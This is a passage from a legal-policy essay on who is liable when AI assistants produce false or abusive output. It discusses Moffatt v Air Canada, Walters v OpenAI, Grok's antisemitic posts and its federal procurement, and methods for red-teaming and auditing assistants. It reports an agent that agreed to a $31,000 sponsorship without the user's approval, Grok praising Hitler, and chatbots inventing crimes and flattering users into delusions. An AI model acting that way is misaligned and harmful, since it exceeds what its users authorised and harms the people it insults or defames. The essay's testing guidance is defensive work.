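Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not say why. Rivers thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held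 that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. A worker arguing that a staff assistant's reply was her employer's own communication would quote that passage.

Rivers found, in one short paragraph, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline's only argument was that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. It did not explain why a passenger should trust one page more than another, or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

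The airline had given Rivers almost nothing else to consider. It did not say what kind of chatbot it used, and the decision mentions no evidence that anyone had tested the chatbot or compared its answers with the fare rules. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff without producing them. It offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure.

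Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 (Canadian) in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. With so little at stake, the airline had an employee argue the case, and Rivers decided it from written submissions. Air Canada did not try to prove that it had taken any care, so the ruling is a poor guide to how much would have been enough.

### An invented accusation of embezzlement

OpenAI defended itself much more thoroughly than Air Canada had when it was sued by Mark Walters, who presents two nationally syndicated American radio programmes about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The ABA Journal reports that he gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint and it replied that it could not open the link. After further requests, it produced a summary saying the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling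 the foundation's money, which the lawsuit did not do.

Riehl had several reasons to doubt the summary. AEI, a Washington think tank, notes that ChatGPT had told him it had no information about the period in which the complaint was filed. OpenAI also warned users repeatedly, including in its terms of use, that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information. Riehl already knew that it sometimes gave what he called "flat-out fictional responses", and, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, he had the complaint to check against. Within about 90 minutes he established that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

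On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason, of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, identifies three independent grounds for the ruling. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating actual facts, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. Before the hearing, Walters had conceded under questioning that he had suffered no actual loss.

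### Why the negligence argument failed

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT to the public knowing that the chatbot made things up. The judge held that this would be strict liability, meaning liability regardless of how careful the defendant was. She reasoned that, under Walters' argument, a developer could not operate a language model without being liable for every mistake it produced, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

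Georgia law instead compares a publisher with others in its profession. Walters therefore had to show what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, and that OpenAI had fallen short of them. He offered no evidence of either. OpenAI's expert witness, Dr White, testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce invented answers and called its efforts "industry-leading", and Walters did not challenge this testimony. Because the judge classed Walters as a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The judge rejected his claim of actual malice too and, in a passage that Goldman quotes, credited OpenAI with substantial efforts to avoid such errors and to warn users about them.

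Goldman, a law professor, thinks the claim was so weak that the case offers other courts only limited guidance. He also doubts the comparison with industry practice, since a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the standard by which the court judges it. American courts have long been able to find a company at fault even when it follows industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found tug owners at fault for not carrying working radios, although the industry had not generally adopted them. Under the British test, leading the industry would be an even weaker defence, because a company can be ahead of all its competitors and still omit a cheap and obvious precaution.

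NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You’re a Criminal. Can You Sue?* summarises a brief to the court in which a law clinic at New York University suggested a position between those of the two parties. The clinic agreed that general awareness of errors should not amount to negligence, because then nobody could offer such a system. But it worried about people who would have no remedy even if a company knew its chatbot kept repeating the same false accusation. The clinic's position is close to the rule on notice in American harassment law, and it suits hostile output well. An employer that knows only that language models occasionally abuse people is in a different position from one that has read three complaints about its own assistant.

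### Later rulings on false statements by AI systems

There is no known appeal in *Walters*. Walters's lawyer told the ABA Journal that he was considering the options, but Tedone, writing in July 2026, treats the ruling as still standing.

A Delaware court declined to follow it that same month, in a similar case at an earlier stage. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams let an activist proceed with a claim that Google's AI products had falsely accused him of sexual assault, stalking and other crimes. Google relied on *Walters* and on its warnings to users. The judge replied that *Walters* was decided after the parties had exchanged evidence, whereas she did not yet know what Google's warning said, how prominent it was or which users had seen it.

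Starbuck also says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements he is suing over. In *Walters*, there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output at issue would probably be false. If Starbuck proves that the right people at Google read his letters and did nothing, he will have a much stronger case than Walters had. At this stage, though, the judge had to accept his allegations as true. She also credited the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, which may well be made up too.

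A German court has been less sympathetic to the supplier. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, from describing a publisher as a subscription fraudster. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* explains that the court held Google directly liable because the overview made new assertions that appeared in none of the pages it cited. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to the German broadcaster DW, the court rejected this partly because the reader saw no sign that the content might be unreliable, so the ruling leaves open whether a prominent warning would have helped Google. The order was an interim injunction, which in German law does not depend on negligence, so it offers little guidance on reasonable care. However, it gives no support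 to a company that denies responsibility for what its system writes.

### What a deployer can borrow from a supplier's defence

An employer that gives staff an AI assistant is in Air Canada's position rather than OpenAI's, because it did not train the model and cannot testify about how it was trained. It could cite its supplier's work as a reason for choosing the product if it had looked at that work before buying. But Dr White's evidence was about factual errors, and a model that seldom makes them may still produce racial abuse. The employer would also need its own evidence about the parts of the assistant it controls.

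Moffatt had to prove negligence and succeeded largely because Air Canada explained nothing. Silence would be even more dangerous for a British employer pleading the all-reasonable-steps defence, because the employer must prove that defence. A worker could therefore win without calling an expert. An American worker relying on negligence would be in a position closer to Walters's. She would have to show what a careful employer would have done, and she would be unwise to argue only that everybody knows chatbots go wrong.

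*Walters* gives employers one useful argument, which is that knowing a system can fail should not be enough to prove a lack of care. If it were, testing and monitoring would make no difference to liability, and the firm with 2.2 million conversations a year would be at fault from the day it switched its assistant on. A tribunal that wanted to encourage precautions would have good reason to avoid that result, as the Georgia judge did.

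### Whether a warning can excuse an insult

Many chatbots warn users that AI can make mistakes. Such a warning helped OpenAI against Walters' defamation claim, because a false accusation damages his reputation only if someone else takes it seriously, and a reader who has been told to doubt the output is less likely to do so. A warning can also weaken a misrepresentation claim, because the claimant must have reasonably relied on the statement. Air Canada does not seem to have given such a warning, and its argument that Moffatt should have checked another page failed.

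An insult harms differently from an inaccurate statement. If an assistant calls a worker a racial slur while summarising her payslip, she has nothing to verify, and she may feel humiliated even if she knows the remark is baseless. A warning that statements might be inaccurate does not address that harm.

The employer's best reply is that a warning affects how a reasonable person would take the words, which matters under both British and American law. A worker who understands that the assistant is a program with no opinion of her may be less hurt than if her manager had said the same thing. This argument has some merit, but she would usually know she was talking to software even if nobody warned her, so the warning adds little. The argument also gets weaker if the abuse continues, because the worker may reasonably start to resent the people who leave the assistant running.

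A warning also does not amount to consent. A worker who has to use the assistant for her job does not agree to abuse by clicking past a notice. An employer could hardly defend a claim over a supervisor's racism by pointing to a sign saying that supervisors make mistakes. Section 144 of the Equality Act makes a contract term unenforceable if it purports to exclude or limit the Act's protection, so the notice could not be made into a waiver either. A more candid warning that the assistant may occasionally produce offensive remarks might even help the worker, since it would show that the employer had foreseen the harm.

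Warnings should count for more when hostile output is a factual claim. Suppose the assistant tells a manager that a colleague got her promotion by sleeping with a director. The harm to the colleague depends partly on whether the manager believes the claim, and a clear warning might stop him from repeating it. But she could still find the claim degrading if she saw it. Tedone also doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers their current weight as people come to trust AI systems more and use them for professional decisions.

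The same space on the screen could be more useful if it told workers how to report an offensive reply and whom to contact. That would itself be a precaution, but only if someone dealt with the reports.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

Even if the law holds the deployer responsible, the people deciding a case may instinctively blame the software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues examined what happens to that blame when the law does not allow it. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

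Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the person who used the AI system, and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) had blamed the AI system in at least one. This produced 97 sets of answers in which participants had to reassign the system's share.

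In 71 of the 97 (73%), some of the AI system's share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of all going to the deployer. That figure overstates the problem. Suppose a participant first gives the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. If she then removes the AI system's share and scales up the other three in proportion, they become about 12%, 47% and 41%. The study counts this as a shift towards the victim and the user, although she has not changed her mind about how the three compare. A stricter measure counts only shares that rose by more than scaling would explain. On that measure, blame shifted to the victim or user in 26 of 95 usable sets of answers (27%). One participant who began with the shares above ended by giving the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%.

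The stricter figure is the better guide, and it is still worrying for a worker with a hostile assistant. She is often both the user and the victim, because she typed the request that produced the insult, so she is blamed whether people fault the user or the victim. A juror might assume that she phrased the request badly.

None of the four cases involved harassment, however, and in two of them the researchers wrote the story so that the deployer did nothing to cause the harm. Blaming the user more in those cases may have been reasonable. The participants also answered alone, without hearing lawyers' arguments or talking to other jurors. Juries in Title VII cases do not divide fault into percentages, and British employment tribunals have no juries. The study is best read as evidence of a temptation to blame the user, which a worker's lawyer should anticipate, for example by showing the tribunal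 the worker's exact words to the assistant.

In a final stage, the researchers explained legal rules under which a small change in the percentages could greatly change who paid. Few participants changed their answers enough to matter, with 10 of 258 sets of answers crossing the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that was not told the rules. The researchers therefore suggest letting a victim recover full compensation from any careless deployer or user, since jurors seem unlikely to abuse such a rule. They acknowledge that this would not help a victim whom the jurors had blamed.

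### The "Reasonable Agent" proposal

*Moffatt* and *Walters* leave what reasonable care requires so vague that a list of specific duties would be useful. *Acting with AI* (Yao, June 2026) proposes one for agentic systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. In one of its examples, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing about $31,000.

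Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity, in which people who act together fit their plans to each other's and adjust as they go. An AI agent only appears to do this, so its developer should build in features that keep it within what the user has agreed to. The proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard has four:

- The agent must describe any high-risk action and obtain confirmation before taking it.
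- It must show how uncertain its advice is and where the advice came from.
- It must check at intervals that it is still pursuing the user's goals, especially when a conversation becomes sensitive.
- The developer or deployer must keep records of prompts, actions and approvals that nobody can quietly alter.

This standard is attractive to a court because the court can check whether these features exist without judging the quality of a model's output. The danger is that the features may exist but not work, like the policy at the restaurant in Racine. Yao acknowledges that the standard needs testing and that users may get into the habit of clicking through confirmations.

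Its main weakness for hostile output is that Yao designed it for systems that take actions, and addressed it chiefly to their developers. Confirmation would help if an assistant were about to post a demeaning message in a group chat, because somebody could stop it. It cannot help a worker who reads the insult on her own screen, because she sees the words before she can refuse them. Displaying uncertainty fails for the same reason as a general warning about mistakes. The periodic checks might catch a long conversation that was turning abusive, but probably not a single remark in answer to a routine question. Yao leaves such simple exchanges of request and reply to the ordinary law on defective products and warnings.

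The duty to keep records transfers much better to employers. Yao argues that if a company controls the logging and the logs are missing or incomplete, a court may draw an adverse inference or make the company prove its case. Rivers drew such an inference against Air Canada over a $380 fare, and a tribunal could do the same to an employer that had switched off its assistant's conversation history.

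## Grok: repeated hostile output and adoption for government staff

Whether an employer took reasonable care depends partly on what it knew, or should have known, about the risk. This is hard to establish for most AI systems because suppliers seldom publish their failures. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is an exception because it posted racist and antisemitic material in public in 2025 and xAI explained how this had happened. Meanwhile, US government agencies were deciding whether to give Grok to their staff. No government worker is known to have complained that Grok harassed her, so the episode doesn't show who would win such a claim, but it does show what it might mean for an employer to have notice of a product's record.

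### The unauthorised change of May 2025

Grok has its own app and replies publicly to users of X, Musk's social network. On 14 May 2025 it began replying to X users with claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that an unauthorised change to the system prompt of the X version had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not say what happened to whoever was responsible. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

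xAI promised three safeguards. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that anyone could comment on changes. It would stop employees from altering the prompt without a review. And it would set up a team, working around the clock, to deal with bad answers that its automatic systems had missed.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published prompt, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that affected how the X version handled users' posts. xAI said the update accidentally restored old instructions, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" (Storyboard18, *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after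 Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*). Grok began to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. It made antisemitic comments and praised Hitler.

The update was live for 16 hours. On the evening of 8 July xAI froze Grok's account on X, although people could still use the chatbot privately. In its first response, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, and credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it identify problems quickly. A few days later it apologised. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI had deleted the old code, "refactored the entire system" and was publishing the new system prompt.

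Musk gave a different explanation. On 12 July, in a post quoted by Maginative, he said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the underlying language model, which other Grok products may share. If the fault was only in the code for X, a workplace version would not have it. If the model tended to produce such material, every product built on it would need some protection. The two explanations could both be true, since bad instructions can bring out a tendency that the model learned in training.

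### Why the recurrence counts against the safeguards

In *Gehlen*, the appeal panel accepted that harassment after training can be some evidence that the training was poor. By the same reasoning, Grok's antisemitic posts are evidence about the safeguards xAI had promised less than eight weeks earlier.

Publishing the prompts helped somewhat, because a buyer who checked GitHub that weekend could have seen the new line about political incorrectness. But the old instructions returned through other code, so the published prompt apparently gave no warning of them. xAI had also promised a review, but its explanation does not make clear whether anyone reviewed the 7 July update. If nobody did, the safeguard was too narrow, because it covered the prompt but not other code that could add instructions; otherwise, the reviewer missed the old instructions.

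Of xAI's measures, the monitoring team is the hardest to defend. xAI had promised that the team would catch what other measures missed, yet Grok kept posting hostile content publicly for much of a day, and xAI thanked its users for finding the problem.

xAI could fairly reply that somebody changed the prompt without permission in May, whereas the July fault was an accident in a software update, and that a safeguard against one need not stop the other. That is a reasonable defence of the review process but not of the monitoring, which should have worked whatever the cause. A buyer in July 2025 therefore had good reason to ask for evidence that the new safeguards worked, and not simply for another list of them.

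### Sexualised images in early 2026

Grok came under scrutiny again in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites researchers' estimates that it produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation that could bring a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, also lists inquiries in the European Union, India and Malaysia.

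Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in mid-October and does not appear to have announced a final decision against Grok. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom also expressed concern in mid-October about illegal hate and terrorist content on X. That concern was about how X handles posts its users report, so a buyer should not treat it as a ruling on the chatbot.

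X responded to the images by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Musk also limited the image tools to paying customers, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). Neither measure would help an employer much, since its staff would be using a paid product. If an employee used the office assistant to make a sexual image of a colleague, a British tribunal would probably ask why the employer had left the image tool on.

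### The General Services Administration's tests

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts on behalf of US federal agencies. It met xAI on 4 June 2025, a month before the antisemitic posts. *Wired* reported that the posts ended plans for a deal. GSA did not confirm this, and told FedScoop, a government technology news site, that it was considering all AI companies "equally".

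That summer GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said that to approve a family of models, staff ran a set of evaluations on it and took the results to a safety board. He told FedScoop that GSA was only measuring Grok 3 and Grok 4 and had not put them into operation.

The safety team tried to reproduce the faults reported in the press, looked for their root cause and tested for systematic bias, according to an unnamed official in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The office of GSA's chief data officer then decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. On 25 September, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could buy Grok models for 42 cents each. The offer runs until March 2027.

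GSA's handling of Grok is the best example of a careful buyer in this episode. GSA knew how Grok had failed, tried to reproduce the failure, and approved it only afterwards. But the public has only an official's description of the tests. xAI said it had already removed the code it blamed for the July posts, so even if the tests produced no hostile output, they might have shown only that this fix had worked.

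In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that a GSA team had sent senior officials a report on Grok's safety problems. According to the newspaper, the team wrote that the problems reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not limited to unusual cases. GSA had also kept Grok off USAi, a platform where federal employees can try different models, largely because of safety concerns. Josh Gruenbaum, the official in charge of federal purchasing, replied that GSA had followed its procedures and would keep Grok available to buy.

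The approval and the report may be consistent. "Unguarded" presumably means without extra filters or instructions, so GSA may have thought Grok acceptable for an agency that added them. In that case, each agency would need to add these protections and check that they worked. An agency that deployed Grok without them could not rely on GSA's approval, because GSA's own staff had criticised that configuration.

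Others objected to the purchase altogether. More than 30 advocacy groups wrote to the White House budget office in August 2025 to argue against federal use of Grok, and several Democratic lawmakers raised concerns with GSA. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) lists a second letter, sent in October, and sent a third in February after the images appeared.

Civilian agencies have made little use of Grok. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (May 2026) counted more than 400 AI projects with a named supplier in the government's 2025 records. Only three involved xAI or Grok, while 234 used technology based on OpenAI's models. One person told Reuters that xAI had lost a bid at the Department of Veterans Affairs because the chatbot did not meet the department's requirements. A Pentagon source told Reuters that Grok was "just not the best model out there",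 so low use is weak evidence that agencies were worried about abuse.

### The Pentagon's platform for three million staff

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, moved faster at first. In July 2025, about a week after the antisemitic posts, it named xAI as one of four AI contractors (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). xAI's contract was worth up to $200 million. In December the Department agreed to put Grok on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform for about three million military and civilian personnel. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, in remarks published by Air University, that Grok would "go live later this month".

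Grok went live on GenAI.mil, the Department of War's AI portal, on 31 August. The Department announced that 1.7 million people had already used the portal, where Google's Gemini had been available since December. OpenAI's ChatGPT arrived on the same day as Grok, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), so staff can now choose among three assistants. Reuters reports that xAI, which makes Grok, had also become one of seven companies on the Department's classified networks in May.

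In its announcement, the Department said that Grok for Government has an authorisation called Impact Level 5, which lets it handle sensitive but unclassified information. The authorisation concerns data security, so a system could meet the standard and still insult the person using it. The Department did not mention any test for abusive output.

Much of what is known about internal concerns over Grok comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. They said the National Security Agency had found particular security problems with Grok in a classified review in November 2024. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office had declined to pursue Grok, partly because its safeguards were weak and xAI had done too little red-teaming. More recently, the team of Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had sent memos about Grok's safety up the chain of command.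 Johnson resigned in February 2026, in part because he thought safety had become an afterthought, the newspaper's sources said. When the newspaper contacted him, he referred it to a post praising his team and saying it had faced "impossible situations". A Pentagon spokesman said the Department was "excited" to have xAI on board.

On 15 March Warren asked Hegseth whether the Department had put Grok through its usual test and evaluation process and, if so, what the tests were. Her letter was mainly about classified systems, but the answer would have been just as useful for GenAI.mil. The launch announcement five months later did not include that information.

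Grok may have been tested, since press releases often omit technical work and the Department may have spent some of the seven-month delay on it. But tests that an employer never described would not help it defend itself in a British tribunal.

### What a buyer should have known at each date

xAI's statement in May 2025 showed that its controls on Grok's system prompt had failed, which gave buyers a reason to ask how the promised review would work. Grok's posts were not yet a strong warning of harassment, since they mostly showed a bizarre fixation on one political subject. Some officials may have wanted to use Grok even without their department's approval. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records a Reuters report from that month that Musk's cost-cutting team had told Department of Homeland Security staff to use Grok, although the department had not approved it. The department denied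 that the team had pushed any particular tool.

After 8 July no buyer could reasonably claim to be unaware of the risk, because the posts were widely reported. They attacked people for their religion and ethnicity, both protected characteristics under harassment law. An employer that hires someone with a well-publicised history of racist abuse can hardly call further abuse unforeseeable, and the same argument could apply to a chatbot.

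A buyer who knows about a product's record can still buy it without being negligent, but has to investigate, as GSA did. The Defense Department's contract came too soon after the posts for a thorough test of xAI's repairs, but it did not give Grok to its general staff for another 13 months. It would be fairer to judge the precautions it had in place when it did.

By that day it had received much more specific warnings, if The Wall Street Journal's account is right. Johnson's memos would matter most, because a large organisation can plausibly say its managers missed a newspaper article, but not that it was unaware of a warning from the office it set up to give such warnings. The court in *Racine* similarly refused to ignore what the restaurant's managers knew, because the employer had chosen them to receive complaints.

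A private firm considering Grok in 2026 would not have seen those memos, but it could have read xAI's statements, the press reports and a 2026 assessment by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Lawfare reports that the assessment found that Grok "amplifies toxicity rather than steering to safer ground". These sources would be enough to require the firm to test Grok before giving it to staff.

### The case for the buyer

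The buyer's best argument is that the Grok on X and the Grok at work are different products. xAI traced both 2025 faults to instructions for the X version. It left private chats running when it froze the account on X, which suggests it thought the problem affected only public replies. According to Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, an automated summary of press reports, xAI told the White House that its government platform was separate and that safety fixes were under way. By August 2026, the July 2025 fault was also more than a year old.

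Treating every published failure as a reason not to buy would also be bad policy. Other suppliers' chatbots fail too, and xAI was fairly open about what went wrong. If buyers avoided any company that explained its faults, suppliers would disclose less.

A buyer might also want Grok for a task it does unusually well. People familiar with the discussions told The Wall Street Journal that US officials had found it good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. This is a good reason to give Grok to staff who run war games, but it hardly justifies giving it to three million other people.

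These arguments are strong enough that a tribunal should not treat the posts on X as proof that a workplace version was unsafe. But they all depend on facts that the buyer could have checked. Musk's remark about the foundation model and the GSA team's report both gave buyers a reason to doubt that the problem was confined to X. The Defense Department's original plan also made the workplace version more like the one on X. The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* promised staff "real‑time global insights from the X platform". In July, Grok had echoed posts on X. The Department did not mention that feature when it launched Grok in August, so it may have dropped it.

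### Which precautions would have helped

A buyer can use Grok's past failures to decide what to test. Since Grok had echoed extremist posts, the buyer could put an abusive message among the documents the assistant searches and ask it for a neutral summary. Musk had also called Grok "too compliant to user prompts", so the buyer could ask it to mock a colleague to see whether it refuses. The buyer would need to test the version its staff would use, with the same system prompt, filters and connected files. The tests would take a few people a few days, which is little work for an organisation of any size.

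No test in June 2025 could have found the July fault, however, because the update that caused it did not yet exist. To guard against such faults, a buyer needs some control over changes. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes GSA's new standard clause for AI contracts, which requires a supplier to tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that materially weakens safeguards or increases bias. Contracting officers could use the clause from the start of October 2026 and may add it to existing contracts.

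A seven-day reporting deadline is too long for a fault like this. The July update was live for 16 hours, so the supplier could have reported it days after the damage was over and still met the deadline. The supplier might not have realised it had anything to report, since xAI identified the cause only by investigating afterwards. The clause also lets the government run its own automated assessments and suspend the system at any time. Those powers are more useful because they do not depend on the supplier noticing its own mistake.

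Delaying updates would have worked better. A buyer that waited even two days before accepting a change would have avoided the July fault, because X users would have found it first. But delay also holds up fixes, so the buyer would need a way to accept urgent ones. It would also need a supplier willing to keep the old version running. xAI has released some older models, including Grok 2.5, for anyone to run on their own computers. A buyer that ran one of these would have full control over updates but a less capable assistant.

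Limiting features takes even less effort. An employer whose staff write reports and fill in travel forms can do without an image generator or a live feed from X. Switching them off would remove two known sources of trouble without requiring the employer to predict how Grok might fail next.

Finally, a buyer could choose another product. Cost would not justify a federal agency's choice of Grok, because OpenAI and Anthropic were each offering their models for $1 a year when GSA priced Grok at 42 cents. The Defense Department said it offered several assistants to avoid depending on one supplier. That is a sensible aim, and the choice of assistants also lets a worker who distrusts Grok use Gemini or ChatGPT instead. If her manager required her to use Grok, she would lose that protection, and the Department would need a much better reason for having chosen it.

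## What tests before release can and cannot prove

An employer that relied on its test results before a tribunal would have to say much more than federal officials have said about their tests of Grok. It would need to explain which conversations it tried, who judged the replies, and what it could justifiably conclude from the results.

Testing finds common faults with little effort. It cannot show that an AI assistant for staff will never abuse anyone, and even showing that abuse is very rare takes far more tests than most people would guess.

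### Questions drawn from ordinary work

A deployer would start with tasks its staff do, such as drafting a reference or asking about sick pay. It would then write several versions of each task that differ only in what they reveal about the worker. One might come from Daniel, another from Fatima, and others might mention a wheelchair or time off for prayer. If the replies differ in tone, the changed detail is the likely reason. But the deployer has to run each version several times, because a language model rarely gives the same answer twice.

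The versions should also differ in dialect. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and found that it gave worse replies to questions in minoritised English dialects and that typing errors widened the gap. Their method only requires putting questions to the chatbot, so an employer could use it without the supplier's help. For assistants that staff speak to, *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) reports that the quality of replies was less consistent for some accents than for others.

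Both studies measured poor service, which would seldom amount to harassment. But they suggest that if a personnel department writes every test question in standard English, it will not learn how the assistant treats part of its workforce. Tone also needs attention, because a filter that looks for slurs would miss a passive-aggressive reply. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), an interview study, a non-binary participant recalled that ChatGPT became passive-aggressive after recognising their identity, though one recollection does not show how often this happens.

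The deployer's own system prompt, filters and archives belong in the test too, because a finished product can behave differently from the model behind it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's ordinary app with the API, which programmers use to reach the same model. In 56 conversations of 20 turns each, a simulated user explored conspiracy theories or showed signs of delusion. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, through the API as in the app. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app than through the API. Each combination of model and access route had only 14 conversations, but the results are reason enough not to treat a supplier's tests of the bare model as tests of the product that staff will use.

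### Long conversations and upset users

Many safety tests consist of one message and one reply. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, measured what such tests can miss. With three mental health support workers, they wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks in which the user also mentions five signs of distress, such as poor sleep and loss of appetite. They compared a version with all five signs in the last message to one with a sign every fifth turn. The support workers decided what a good final reply would do, from gently suggesting help to putting the task aside.

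The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models. Four of the models met the support workers' standard in 26–59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3–6% when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did better, at 68–97% and 59–87%. The researchers measured failure to help, not abuse, and used no system prompt. A deployer could copy the design by letting a worker's disability and her quarrel with a manager emerge gradually during a request for help with a report, then comparing the final reply with the reply to a single message containing the same facts.

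Some test users should also begin politely, then become frustrated and lose their temper. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examined 777,453 real conversations and found that users' insults and threats tended to build up during a session, whereas attempts to trick the model usually came in the first message.

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with scripted users who kept asking for help with a harmless task while becoming steadily more abusive over five turns. Of the 384 conversations, the models flatly ended none in the first three turns, four in the fourth and 62 (16%) in the fifth. A three-turn test would have missed this reaction. The researchers did not measure whether the models insulted the user back, so an employer would have to check that itself.

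### Red-teaming and scoring

Scripted questions cover faults the deployer has thought of, and red-teamers look for others. A deployer can use its own staff as red-teamers, ideally including members of the groups most likely to suffer the abuse, since they may recognise a demeaning remark that others overlook. The useful result is a record of each fault, what the deployer did about it, and whether the repair worked when the red-teamers tried again.

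Software can do some of this work. Petri, a widely used tool, uses three language models. An auditor invents a situation and plays the user, the target is the system under test, and a judge grades the conversation afterwards. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers ran 106 scenarios three times each, with up to 15 turns per conversation, producing about 318 transcripts for every model they tested. Their judge looked for bizarre or concerning behaviour, so an employer would need to write scenarios and grading instructions about harassment at work. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor elicits can depend on the background material it receives. An employer should keep that material with the results, because an audit that finds no problems means little if the auditor had no information about the workplace.

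People cannot read thousands of transcripts closely, so a second model usually does the first round of scoring. These models are better at some judgements than others. Guey and colleagues compared three model judges with human coders, using a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The judges scored 0.84 at spotting an outright end to the conversation, but only 0.64 to 0.68 for subtler kinds of withdrawal. Model judges would probably also be better at spotting slurs than condescension.

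Human scorers disagree too. The two research assistants who graded each conversation for Kirgis and colleagues agreed only moderately (correlation 0.41). *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a practical remedy: have people label a small sample, use it to estimate how often the judge misses failures or raises false alarms, and adjust the result for those errors. For a British employer, the labels should follow the Equality Act's definition of harassment. A scorer who asks whether the assistant meant to offend would repeat the mistake on Allay's training slides.

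### What 3,000 clean tests establish

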